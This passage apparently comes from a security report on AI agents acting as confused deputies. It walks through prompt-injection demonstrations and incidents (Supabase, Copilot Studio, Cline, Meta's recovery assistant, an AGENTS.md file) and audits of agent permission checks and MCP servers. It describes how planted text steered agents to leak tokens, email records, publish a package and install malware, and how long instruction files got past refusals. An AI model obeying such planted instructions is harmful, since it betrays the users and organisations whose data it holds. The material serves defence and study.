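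A developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. One of them contains instructions to read a table of private access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor does so, and the customer sees the tokens. A support worker fooled by the same ticket could not leak them, because his login does not give him access to the table.

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denies that its software "bypasses" row-level security, which it says is fully enforced, but concedes that the assistant had higher privileges in this case. Both statements are accurate, because the database enforced its rules and those rules exempted the assistant's login. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. Its staff complained on Hacker News that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process or answered its messages.

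Supabase already recommended a read-only mode when the demonstration appeared. Willison points out that this mode blocks the attack because the assistant can't write the tokens into a ticket. By September 2025, Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings and tried classifiers. It concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Its main advice is never to connect an agent to live customer data.

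In read-only mode the assistant can still read the tokens, so the mode helps only if there is no other way to send them out, such as the image that EchoLeak used. Supabase's documentation still recommends the mode, but the user has to switch it on.

### Agents built with Copilot Studio

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build agents and connect them to their data. In early 2025, Zenity Labs tested a copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio and set to respond to any email. An email with planted text got the copy to send the attacker customer records from Salesforce, a sales database. Office 365 IT Pros, though instinctively suspicious of security firms' reports, called this one sobering in *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025).

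Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and Zenity's attack emails stopped working. In a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, Zenity reported that its tests suggested the fix was mainly a classifier. If so, Microsoft had blocked Zenity's wording but left open other ways to make the same request.

In November 2025 another firm, Capsule Security, found a second route into Copilot Studio agents, which it named ShareLeak. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, a VentureBeat article from April 2026, describes the attack. The attacker types instructions into a field of a public form built with SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The agent reads the submission as part of its normal operation, looks up records through the connections its builder gave it, and emails them to the attacker through Outlook. In Capsule's test, a safety mechanism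 flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still went out. The data-loss prevention check allowed the email because sending mail with Outlook was an authorized action.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. Claw Times, a news site, seems to have misread VentureBeat's headline when it reported that the patch had failed to stop the leak. The headline apparently refers to the flagged request in Capsule's test.

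MITRE's catalogue entry for the flaw, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), contains Microsoft's description. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user to exploit it. Microsoft filed it under command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in their input, which is an odd fit for an attack written in ordinary sentences.

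The entry also lists Copilot Studio as a service that runs only on Microsoft's machines, so customers had nothing to install and little opportunity to examine the fix.

### An assistant persuaded directly

Testers from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, gave instructions directly to an agent, whereas the attackers in the earlier cases planted text for somebody else's agent to find. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reported the case in September 2026. The target was a company's internal assistant, which managed code repositories and the pipelines that build and release software. The testers told it that it was taking part in an authorized security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant uploaded copies of sensitive internal repositories there. The company's network rules allowed the upload because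 GitHub was an approved domain.

The assistant used its own authority to read the internal code and the testers' authority to write to the outside repository. The testers handed over their authority much as Hardy wanted customers to, but a credential for the destination doesn't limit what the deputy reads with its own authority and copies there. Help Net Security's account doesn't make clear whether the testers could already open the internal repositories, which determines whether they were overreaching users in Siu and colleagues' sense.

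The testers' statement to the assistant was also partly true, since they were conducting an authorized test. But a thief could have typed the same sentence, and the assistant apparently had no way to check it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof addresses the same situation. The report describes no repair. It is the least detailed of these accounts and names no company or model. The assistant was one company's internal system, so the result may not apply to others.

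### What the permission checks confirmed

The checks in these cases mostly worked as their designers intended.

| Demonstration | What the checks confirmed | What made the result harmful |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The employee may read the documents, and the image comes from an approved domain | An outsider's email chose what to send, and the Teams service would contact any server |
| Jira portal | The engineer may read the data and edit the ticket | The outsider can read the ticket |
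| Supabase | The service login may read the tokens and write to tickets | The customer can read the ticket |
| ShareLeak | The agent may use Outlook | The email went to the attacker |
| Code repositories | GitHub is an approved domain | The testers controlled the account |

Each check covered only one step, but the harm came from moving private data to where an outsider could read it. Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that might be malicious, and a way to send data out. Removing any of the three prevents this kind of theft.

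Google Cloud's *AI Risk and Resilience*, a post about an earlier edition of Mandiant's report, advises operators to watch for suspicious sequences, such as an agent querying a sensitive database and then immediately making an unauthorized call to an outside service. In most of these demonstrations the last call was authorized, so an alarm would need to check whose account or ticket the data was going to.

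The utility's agent can comment on tickets. If people who report leaks can follow their tickets online, an attacker could use those comments to extract anything the agent can read. But the utility's main worry is the pumps, and an attacker can change a set-point without extracting any data. Two of Willison's three elements, access to private data and a way to send it out, are then irrelevant. The agent also can't run in read-only mode, because its job is to change set-points.

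### Frequency of use and durability of the fixes

A demonstration shows that an attack was possible in a real product, but not how often attackers used it. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. An absence of complaints would be weak evidence of this, because a victim would have noticed at most a broken image, and the attack email told Copilot not to cite that email as a source. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because the company runs the servers and could search its own records.

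The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-21520, but it made that assessment two days after the entry appeared. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), a vulnerability listing, gives a 1.4% probability of exploitation within 30 days as of August 2026, long after Microsoft had patched the service.

Later findings are better evidence about whether the fixes cover the general problem. ShareLeak reached Copilot Studio agents through a form after Microsoft had blocked Zenity's emails. In June 2026, about a year after EchoLeak became public, the security firm Varonis announced SearchLeak, a new route into Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis explains in a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that the attacker sends an employee a link to Microsoft's own search page, with instructions in the part of the address meant for a search query. One click submits them as if the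 employee had typed them. A filter on incoming email content would miss these instructions, and a check that trusts whatever the user asks for would let them through. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft has patched this route, and that Copilot still acts with all of the user's existing permissions.

Salesforce made a broader change after Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, its product for building agents. CSO Online (2026) reports that outsiders could plant instructions through public sales enquiry forms. According to Claw Times, Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default before an agent acts by email. That requirement applies however the planted text arrived, but the person confirming the email has to notice where it is going.

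## Attacks observed in deployed systems

In the first half of 2026, outsiders turned privileged AI tools against two companies that had deployed them, Meta and the coding assistant maker Cline. In October a security firm reported a third attack, which it says it stopped in time. The evidence that a confused deputy was responsible is strong for Meta and circumstantial for Cline. For the October case, the only evidence is the firm's own account.

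### The Cline release

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline's open-source software set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues, which are public bug reports or requests, on the project's GitHub page. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed (Rizwan, 2026). The software copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could put instructions there.

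The agent had permission to read the code and write on issues, but not to change the code or publish a release. However, GitHub let the agent's job share a cache, a store of files saved for reuse, with the job that held the credentials for publishing Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who controlled the agent could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then leave tampered copies under the same names. The nightly job would load the copies and run the attacker's code, which would expose the credentials. Those credentials also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

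As in EchoLeak, the attack needed two deputies, the second of which was a conventional program. A review of the agent's own permissions would have missed the danger, because it came from what other programs did with files the agent could write. The water utility would have the same problem if its agent could save files in a folder from which another program loaded the pump schedule.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December and reported it privately on 1 January. He published it on 9 February, after more than a month without a useful reply. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but its staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library from which developers install JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool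 that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline withdrew this version after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog estimate by the company grith.ai that the version was downloaded about 4,000 times. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

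Cline has admitted that the flaw existed, that a token remained valid, and that the release was unauthorized. It is less certain that the thief got the token by planting text for the agent to read. Rizwan presents this as the cause but cites no record of the theft. Before the release, Khan wrote in *Clinejection* that the agent was the most obvious way in, though he couldn't be sure.

There is good circumstantial evidence that the attacker reached Cline's cache through its AI agent. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in a way that Khan recognised as characteristic of a cache-tampering tool he had published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an analysis of the incident, uses a public archive of GitHub activity to trace a series of test issues that the attacker opened and closed up to 31 January from an account called "glthub-actions", with an l in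 place of the first i. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan says, in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude carried out the planted instruction in every test. An attacker could also have reached the cache by hijacking a maintainer's account, but Cline found no unauthorized change to its source code, which makes the agent by far the most likely route.

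Cline calls the actual harm low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged. But the attacker chose what to put in the package, and could have used the same token to send any program to everyone who updated the tool that morning.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by making requests directly to Meta's AI support assistant, without needing to plant any instructions. Meta had launched the assistant in March to help people with problems such as locked accounts.

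Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method shown in a video that pro-Iran hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the owner's home town. He requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to his own email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and he used the code to set a new password. The hackers said that the method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity at login. Attackers took over other accounts, including the Obama White House account, which briefly displayed pro-Iran images.

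This is the best documented of the three cases because Meta had to report it to a regulator. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of 17 April, and a discovery date of 31 May. It is unclear how exact the total is. this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* treats it as a minimum, while a single article in The Decoder uses both "up to" and "at least".

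Meta's breach notice says that the tool "functioned as intended" and attributes the breach to a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address supplied matched the one on the account. According to this explanation, the assistant passed on a request that other software should have refused, whereas most press reports said that hackers had tricked a chatbot. The explanation suits Meta because it puts the fault in an ordinary bug and not in the decision to let a language model handle account recovery. It is also consistent with the attackers' video, in which a plain request was enough.

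This case is therefore a confused deputy of the overreaching-user kind, much like Hardy's compiler. The assistant could change who controlled an account, and a user without that permission told it which account to change. Training the model to be warier would have been a poor remedy, because a thief and a forgetful owner can type the same sentence.

Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta promised to start checking email addresses against its records before restoring the tool. This check doesn't depend on the model and would have stopped the attack. But some people are locked out because they have lost the old email address, and Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that lists relinking a lost address among the assistant's jobs. Those people need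 another way to prove who they are, and thieves will then try to fake whatever proof Meta accepts.

It is unclear exactly when the thefts stopped. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that a day after Meta's spokesman called the issue fixed, more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked.

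### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and treat its contents as instructions. Developers use the file to tell the agent how a project works. On 22 October 2026, in *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the firm Forever Security reported finding an attacker's AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file led the customer's coding agent to try to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever Security says its software blocked the installation.

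Codex obeys an AGENTS.md file if it trusts the folder containing it, so an attacker who plants one in a trusted folder doesn't have to make other text pass for an instruction, as attackers usually do. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that Codex trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. A website can save a file to that folder without a click or a request for permission. A defence that ranked instructions by source would probably have ranked those in the planted file near the top.

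The file was 13 KB long and read like a set of engineering guidelines. The length seems to matter, because the agent refuses a short request to install the package. The attack also changed Codex's settings for the whole computer, so every later session, in any folder, would run the attacker's command. In Forever's laboratory, Codex ran the attack in more than 90% of attempts, and a different file aimed at Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded about half the time.

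Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser fetched it from a compromised website. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration in which a web page dropped a harmless file into the folder. The demonstration confirms the route is possible, but not that the attacker used it.

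KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes its report partly an advertisement, and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The package was certainly malicious, and npm has removed it. The report establishes only one attempt, on one machine, which was blocked. Forever also says that half of its customers at least sometimes start an agent in the Downloads folder. If companies that pay for agent monitoring do this, the habit is probably common elsewhere.

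The researchers say there is no bug for OpenAI or Anthropic to fix, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. This seems too pessimistic. Codex could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or ask before obeying one it hasn't seen. But neither change would let the agent recognise a malicious file in a project that the user had deliberately downloaded.

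### Counting planted text

Single cases can't show how common these attacks are. Two companies have published figures that come closer, though neither counts successful attacks.

A post on Google's security blog describes how the company scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text aimed at AI systems. Software first searched for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then judged what each passage was for and whether it belonged on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the text found by a simple search was harmless discussion of prompt injection by researchers. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts malicious prompts detected by Check Point, a security company that sells protection for AI systems.

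| | Google | Check Point |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Planted text on web pages that Google judged malicious | Long malicious prompts |
| Out of how many | 2–3 billion pages in each monthly snapshot | All the prompts that Check Point observed |
| Change | Up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | Up roughly fivefold from March to May 2026 |
| Latest level | No figure given | Approaching 1% |

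The 32% rise in malicious pages that Google reported between November and February is hard to interpret without a starting number. If Google found 100 such pages in November, it found 132 in February, which would be a tiny change in an archive of that size. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. Its description of the text is more informative than the rise, and says most of it was pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, guidance for AI summaries and requests that AI systems stay away. Google found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, but they were crude and looked like experiments by individual website owners.

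A search for typical phrases is bad at finding the attacks that worked best in the experiments and demonstrations described earlier. Pasquini and colleagues' false diagnosis contained no command to ignore anything, and the EchoLeak email never mentioned AI. The scan also left out most social media, as well as the private channels, such as tickets and email, through which an attacker could reach a particular company's agent. So the finding that attackers are unsophisticated is reliable only for people who leave text on public pages and wait for an agent to read it.

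Check Point reported a fivefold rise in detections of long malicious prompts, which is often cited as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injection. Check Point Research says long prompts are more typical of attacks that arrive through documents or agents, so the pattern "suggests" growth in indirect injection. The company's marketing page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, states without that qualification that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months.

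Even a share of almost 1% is hard to interpret, because a detector that wrongly flagged one in every hundred harmless prompts would report 1% if there were no attacks. A constant rate of false alarms wouldn't explain a fivefold rise, but false alarms could have increased if customers started feeding long documents to their agents or if the detector was updated. A real increase in attacks is at least as plausible. The figures don't show which happened, and a company that sells protection against these attacks has an obvious interest in concluding that they increased.

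In May 2026, Check Point Research also reported that phishing campaigns were hiding text in emails, in zero-size letters or in the background colour, to get them past AI email filters. A filter can't move money or change a server, so the attack can only let a bad email through. But this is more direct evidence of criminals using planted text in their routine work, which Google's scan did not find on the web.

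### Other AI incidents

News reports often place these cases beside two other kinds of incident that have different causes. In the first, attackers use AI as their own tool. Check Point's *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), citing industry reports, describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies by a single person, who used Claude Code to break in and explore the networks and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The AI systems executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. This was not a confused deputy attack, because the AI systems were following the instructions of the person who had deployed them, so the agencies could not have prevented it by restricting their own agents.

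Attackers use configuration files both to misuse their own agents and to turn other people's agents into confused deputies. Check Point reports that criminals get around a commercial model's safety rules by putting a configuration file in their own agent's folder, which the agent loads and trusts in every session. The AGENTS.md attacker used the same kind of file against somebody else's agent.

The second kind involves agents that break into outside systems during security tests without anyone having planted text to mislead them. The fault lies in how far the agent went to complete its task, or in how its developers isolated the test. Checking whose instructions led to an action wouldn't help, because they came from the people running the test. Narrow privileges and a well-isolated test environment would help, so the two problems share some remedies. But a combined count would be a poor measure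 of how often strangers manage to steer other people's agents.

### Why the record is incomplete

A confused deputy's logs show authorized activity. In Meta's systems, each theft presumably looked like an owner recovering an account. The thefts went on for six weeks, and Meta says it discovered them on the day instructions for the method began spreading on Telegram. Forever's software detected the agent in the Downloads folder because the agent was installing a package already known to be malicious. If the package had been unknown, the installation would have looked like the ones coding agents routinely perform.

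The attackers were also easy to notice, because they defaced a former president's account and installed a well-known program on thousands of computers whose owners hadn't asked for it. A thief who only read a few people's messages, or who saved the Cline token for a better opportunity, would have been much harder to detect.

Whether the public hears about a case depends largely on who holds the evidence. Outsiders could reconstruct the Cline attack because the company develops its software in public, where anyone can look up old issues and failed jobs. Even so, Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked every exposed credential, then corrected itself six days later after somebody used one. Its staff had relied on a management page that didn't list the token. The size of the Meta case is known because Maine publishes notices of personal data breaches, but a law about personal data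 wouldn't necessarily require a utility to report a changed set-point.

Companies that sell protection have reason to publicise attacks and to choose striking figures, while victims have reason to say little. The available numbers don't seem sufficient to correct for either bias, so the rate of such attacks remains unknown.

None of the cases above, the latest of which became public in October 2026, caused physical damage or involved an agent that ran a cloud platform, a power or water system, or a government service. This is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened. If a false reading led the water utility's agent to burst an old main, the log would show a low-pressure reading followed by a sensible correction, and the engineers who dug up the pipe would probably blame its age.

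## Audits of how agent software checks permission

Records of real attacks are sparse, but much of the software that developers use to build agents is public, so anyone can inspect it. An auditor assumes that a model will sometimes request the wrong action, because someone deceived it or because it made a mistake. The auditor then examines what the surrounding software checks before it carries out a tool call with the values the model supplied.

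### An approved tool and an unapproved account

Suppose a shop runs a payments agent with a tool that changes the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The operator approved this tool because the shop occasionally needs to change accounts. Text planted in an email then leads the agent to call the tool with an attacker's account number.

Tool gating means deciding in advance which tools an agent may use, while per-call authorization means checking each call's actual values against rules the model cannot change. Suppose an agent tries to send a shop's payout to an account other than the shop's one verified account. Tool gating allows the call because the payout tool is on the approved list, but per-call authorization blocks it because the account number doesn't match.

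Agent software usually also checks that a call has the right form, for example that an amount is a number. The attacker's account number has the right form too, so passing this check does not mean the call is authorized, though it can look that way.

The example comes from Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit. He calls tool gating "capability gating", an unfortunate name because a capability in Hardy's sense, issued for the shop's own account, would have prevented the attack. Tool gating gives the agent a general power and lets the model choose the target, much as Tymshare's licence let the compiler write to whichever file in its directory the customer named.

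### What the June 2026 audit found

Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code for LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general-purpose libraries for building agents, and for the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. He examined only whether the software, by default, checks the actual values in a model's call against a fixed policy before executing it, and refuses the call if the check fails. All three had tool gating, but none had this check by default.

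LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model supplied, usually check the form of the input, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these can't reliably block it. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model asks for a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" message to the model and raises no security alert, although such a request could be an early sign of an attack. In all three frameworks, a person approves calls only if the developer adds that step.

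Stripe's toolkit handles money, so its gaps matter most. An operator can list the permitted actions and restrict what the agent's key can do. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards any amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies. Stripe's own remote server may make further checks, but Mellafe Zuvic could not examine it.

He also ran the payout example in LangChain with a mock merchant system. He wrote the malicious call himself instead of having a model produce it, which is reasonable because he was testing how the library handles a bad call. The call went through LangChain's normal path and changed the account. A companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result.

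Mellafe Zuvic's claim is about the libraries' default behavior. He reports no software vulnerability, attacked no live service, and doesn't claim to have invented per-call authorization. Companies that build on these libraries may have added their own checks, and it is impossible to tell from the libraries alone how many have.

A library also cannot know which bank accounts a shop has verified, so its developers can fairly say that writing the rules is the customer's job. But if the customer has written no rules, the library could refuse to run any tool that moves money until the customer supplies a policy or explicitly turns the check off. At present, a customer who forgets to write rules gets an agent that works well in testing and accepts any account number.

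### A checker and its tests

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model. It runs its checks on each tool call in a fixed order.

| Step | What must be true | Example of a call it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The operator's policy lists the tool | A tool that the agent discovered for itself |
| Values | Every restricted value is on the operator's list | A payout change to an unverified account |
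| Amount | The sum is a finite number between zero and the limit | A refund above the limit |
| Replay protection | The call has a trusted key, where the policy requires one, so that a repeated request can't take effect twice | A payment without its key |
| Default | The call has passed every step without an error | Anything that makes the checker itself fail |

The operator writes the policy, and it must stay fixed during a conversation. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from any model's output, however old. Otherwise, an attacker who misleads a model could get his account onto the verified list and then pass the check.

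The first test used 48 fixed attempts to get around the checker, including account numbers disguised with invisible characters, values of the wrong type and calls without a replay key. None succeeded against the current version, but the tests had exposed a hole in an earlier prototype. The prototype refused an amount $a$ if $a > L$, where $L$ is the limit. Any such comparison with the special value NaN ("not a number") is false, so the prototype let NaN through. The current version allows a payment only if $0 \le a \le L$, which NaN fails.

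In the second test, a GLM-5.2 model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and the checker refused all of them. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls and two produced legitimate ones, which went through.

One person designed the checker, wrote the fixed attacks and chose the attacking model, and the campaign lasted only 40 rounds. Even so, the zeros are more believable than a similar score for a classifier, because an account number is either on the list or not, however persuasive the email that prompted the call. An attacker has to find a programming mistake like the NaN one.

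An attacker could look for something the policy doesn't cover. The values step in the published procedure checks only the fields for which the operator has written a list. An operator who restricts the account number but forgets the address for payment notices leaves that address unrestricted. The payment limit also applies to each payment separately, with no running total, so several different refunds just below it could all pass.

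In a separate test, the checker allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would block real work. A checker that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about one time in eighteen.

### How authority changes along a chain of agents

ScopeGate checks one call by one agent. In many systems, an agent delegates parts of a task to other agents, each with its own tools and credentials. Surapani and colleagues use a hypothetical case to trace how this delegation can go wrong.

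1. A user authorizes an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains planted text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The agent passes the request to a finance agent, but doesn't pass on the limit that the user authorized only reading.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms the caller's identity, but has no way to tell that a stranger's email led to the payment.

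At the fourth step, the finance agent's power to make payments replaces the user's read-only limit. Surapani and colleagues call this authority drift. It can happen without an attacker, because an agent that summarises a task for another agent may leave out a restriction. Authority can also widen over time, because a credential may still work after the task that justified it has ended.

It isn't obvious where to put a check that would stop the payment. Software close to the first agent has access to the user's request, which was only for a summary, but the other agent may call its tool by a route that avoids this software. The payment service handles every payment but can confirm only that the credential is valid. According to Surapani and colleagues, checks near the model generally have more context but are easier to get around than checks near the resource. They recommend several layers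 of checks. The big cloud platforms already let operators restrict which kinds of tool an agent can reach, but the service that receives a call still has no information about which user's task justified it.

One remedy is to issue a new credential at each handover, with less authority than the last and a record of who granted it. The finance agent would then receive permission only to read the invoices. Surapani and colleagues describe this as an intuition that a few early papers share, and researchers have not settled how to express a task's limits precisely enough for software to enforce them.

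*Delegation Without Trust* examines how well existing software confines an agent to the authority delegated to it when an attacker fully controls the model's output. Its two authors work for VotalAI, which sells a control layer for agents. They consider four attacks: misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, reuse of a stolen credential, escalation beyond the task, and a compromised agent further down the chain. They also list eight requirements, such as narrowing authority at every handover and making decisions outside the model.

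The popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default and were open to all four attacks. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools, met one requirement fully and five partly. They gave partial protection against stolen credentials and none against the other attacks.

For these ratings, the VotalAI researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the protocol's specification. They rated the protocol's coverage of key rotation, revocation and audit records differently in their two tables, so individual ratings are partly a matter of judgment. The finding about LangGraph is firmer, because Mellafe Zuvic reached it independently by reading the code.

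The researchers also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues the narrower credentials and checks every call. They simulated 2,000 handovers in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When every agent shared one broad credential, a compromised agent could take all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average. The gap is this large because the set-up paired small tasks with a credential that covered everything. The more useful finding is that an agent's reach under the broker depends on its task and doesn't grow with the organisation's systems. The experiment didn't use a language model, and VotalAI has not released the code.

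The broker would have stopped the payment in the invoice example, because the user delegated only reading. But if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, its credential would also have covered a forged invoice, unless the credential listed the permitted payees. *Delegation Without Trust* reports that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but the broker can block only those that need authority the user did not delegate.

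### One server acting for many clients

Under the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server offers tools to agents and usually holds the credentials for the systems those tools access. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy problem that arises in this setup even when a language model plays no part in causing it.

A proxy server can connect many client programs to another company's file storage, using the same ID for all of them. When a user first approves the connection, the storage company leaves a cookie in his browser so that it needn't ask again. An attacker then registers his own client program with the proxy, gives a web address he controls for receiving the result, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the storage company recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, and skips the consent page. The proxy completes the login and sends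 an access code to the attacker's address. The attacker can now use the storage through the proxy as if he were the user.

The user consented to the proxy acting for one client, and the proxy used that consent for another. The storage company can't tell the two clients apart because they share an ID. The attack works only if there is a shared ID, open registration of clients, a consent cookie, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent separately for each client. The documentation requires proxies to ask separately. A proxy must record which clients each user has approved and, before it contacts the storage company, show the user the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the access.

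The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the protocol's latest revision, sets a related rule for tokens, the strings that software presents to prove it has permission. A server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must never pass a client's token on. If it needs to call another service, it must use a separate token issued for that service. If a server did forward a client's token, the service receiving it might assume that the server had checked it, and that service's logs could name the wrong party.

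Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the Model Context Protocol's software kits. The protocol's draft specification makes authorization optional, and developers can ignore or misread its rules. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) checked how 6,137 servers handled permission. Their analyzer traced the code from each tool to any sensitive operation, looked for a check on who was calling, and made test calls where the code was unclear. In 46.4% of servers, authorization was missing, or the server reused one stored approval for later calls, whoever made them. Huang and colleagues blame the implementations rather than the protocol, though they note that the protocol doesn't say how far a stored approval should extend.

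An attacker must be able to reach a server to exploit its flaws, so a server that accepts connections only from its owner's laptop is much less exposed. Studies of servers on the open internet exclude such cases, and their results are worse. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found authentication deficiencies in 380 of the 414 servers it tested in July 2026. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting one program access to another, and found at least one flaw in every one. These flaws range from minor departures from the standard to letting anyone in, so the shares don't measure how many servers an attacker could take over. If a server does accept calls from anyone, however, an attacker can call its tools himself without deceiving a model.

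### A check with the wrong rule in it

Audits are good at showing that a check is missing. The auditor follows the code from the model's output to the tool and finds no check in between, and a single demonstration like the payout change confirms it. Once a check exists, the auditor can confirm that it runs on every call and blocks the call if the check fails. But the auditor can't tell from the code alone whether the check applies the right rule, because the code doesn't record what the organisation should allow. Siu and colleagues point out that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. For example, two requests to delete the same file can be identical in a program that receives only the call.

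Even a simple list of verified accounts raises this problem. When the shop changes banks, the checker will refuse the new account until somebody adds it. An attacker who can't get past the checker has a reason to send a convincing letter to the bookkeeper who maintains the list. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in the policy keeps a deceived agent from changing the list, but the bookkeeper could still be tricked into adding the attacker's account.

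The water utility already has a kind of per-call check, because its software refuses any set-point outside the pump's rated range. An auditor who asked Mellafe Zuvic's question would find a fixed check on the actual value, applied before the set-point takes effect. But the limit is too high for the districts with older pipes, which the auditor could learn only from the utility's own records. The engineers could lower the limit there, which would stop the worst values a stranger could induce.

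## Privilege separation designs and what their proofs guarantee

Lowering the maximum set-point would still let a stranger who writes a convincing ticket choose any value below it. To prevent this, the software has to take into account whose words led to each call. Privilege separation does this by splitting the agent so the part that reads strangers' text cannot use the powerful permissions.

The designs below are supported by security arguments rather than the test scores used for trained models and classifiers. The arguments show that ordinary software around a model prevents certain outcomes even if an attacker controls everything the model produces after reading his text. Better wording doesn't help the attacker, who has to find a harm that the guarantee doesn't cover or an assumption that fails in practice.

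### Dropping to the author's privileges

The simplest design is the rule that David C passes on, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it reads. If software outside the model enforces this rule, it follows almost immediately that any action a text leads the model to attempt will succeed only if the text's author could have taken that action themselves. The rule covers users who overreach as well as planted text, because a user's request is also text the model reads.

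The software must track who wrote each piece of text and reduce the agent's privileges before the model's next tool call. If the model has read text from several people, the natural extension is to keep only the privileges they all share. Nobody seems to have measured how much this limits agents, but the effect is plainly large, since a single leak report from a member of the public would stop the utility's agent from operating its pumps.

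Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a looser principle that lets an agent keep its privileges. Once the agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns makes some tasks impossible.

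In one pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A calendar entry planted by an attacker cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says, because the email's text comes from the calendar.

### A planner that never reads and a reader that cannot act

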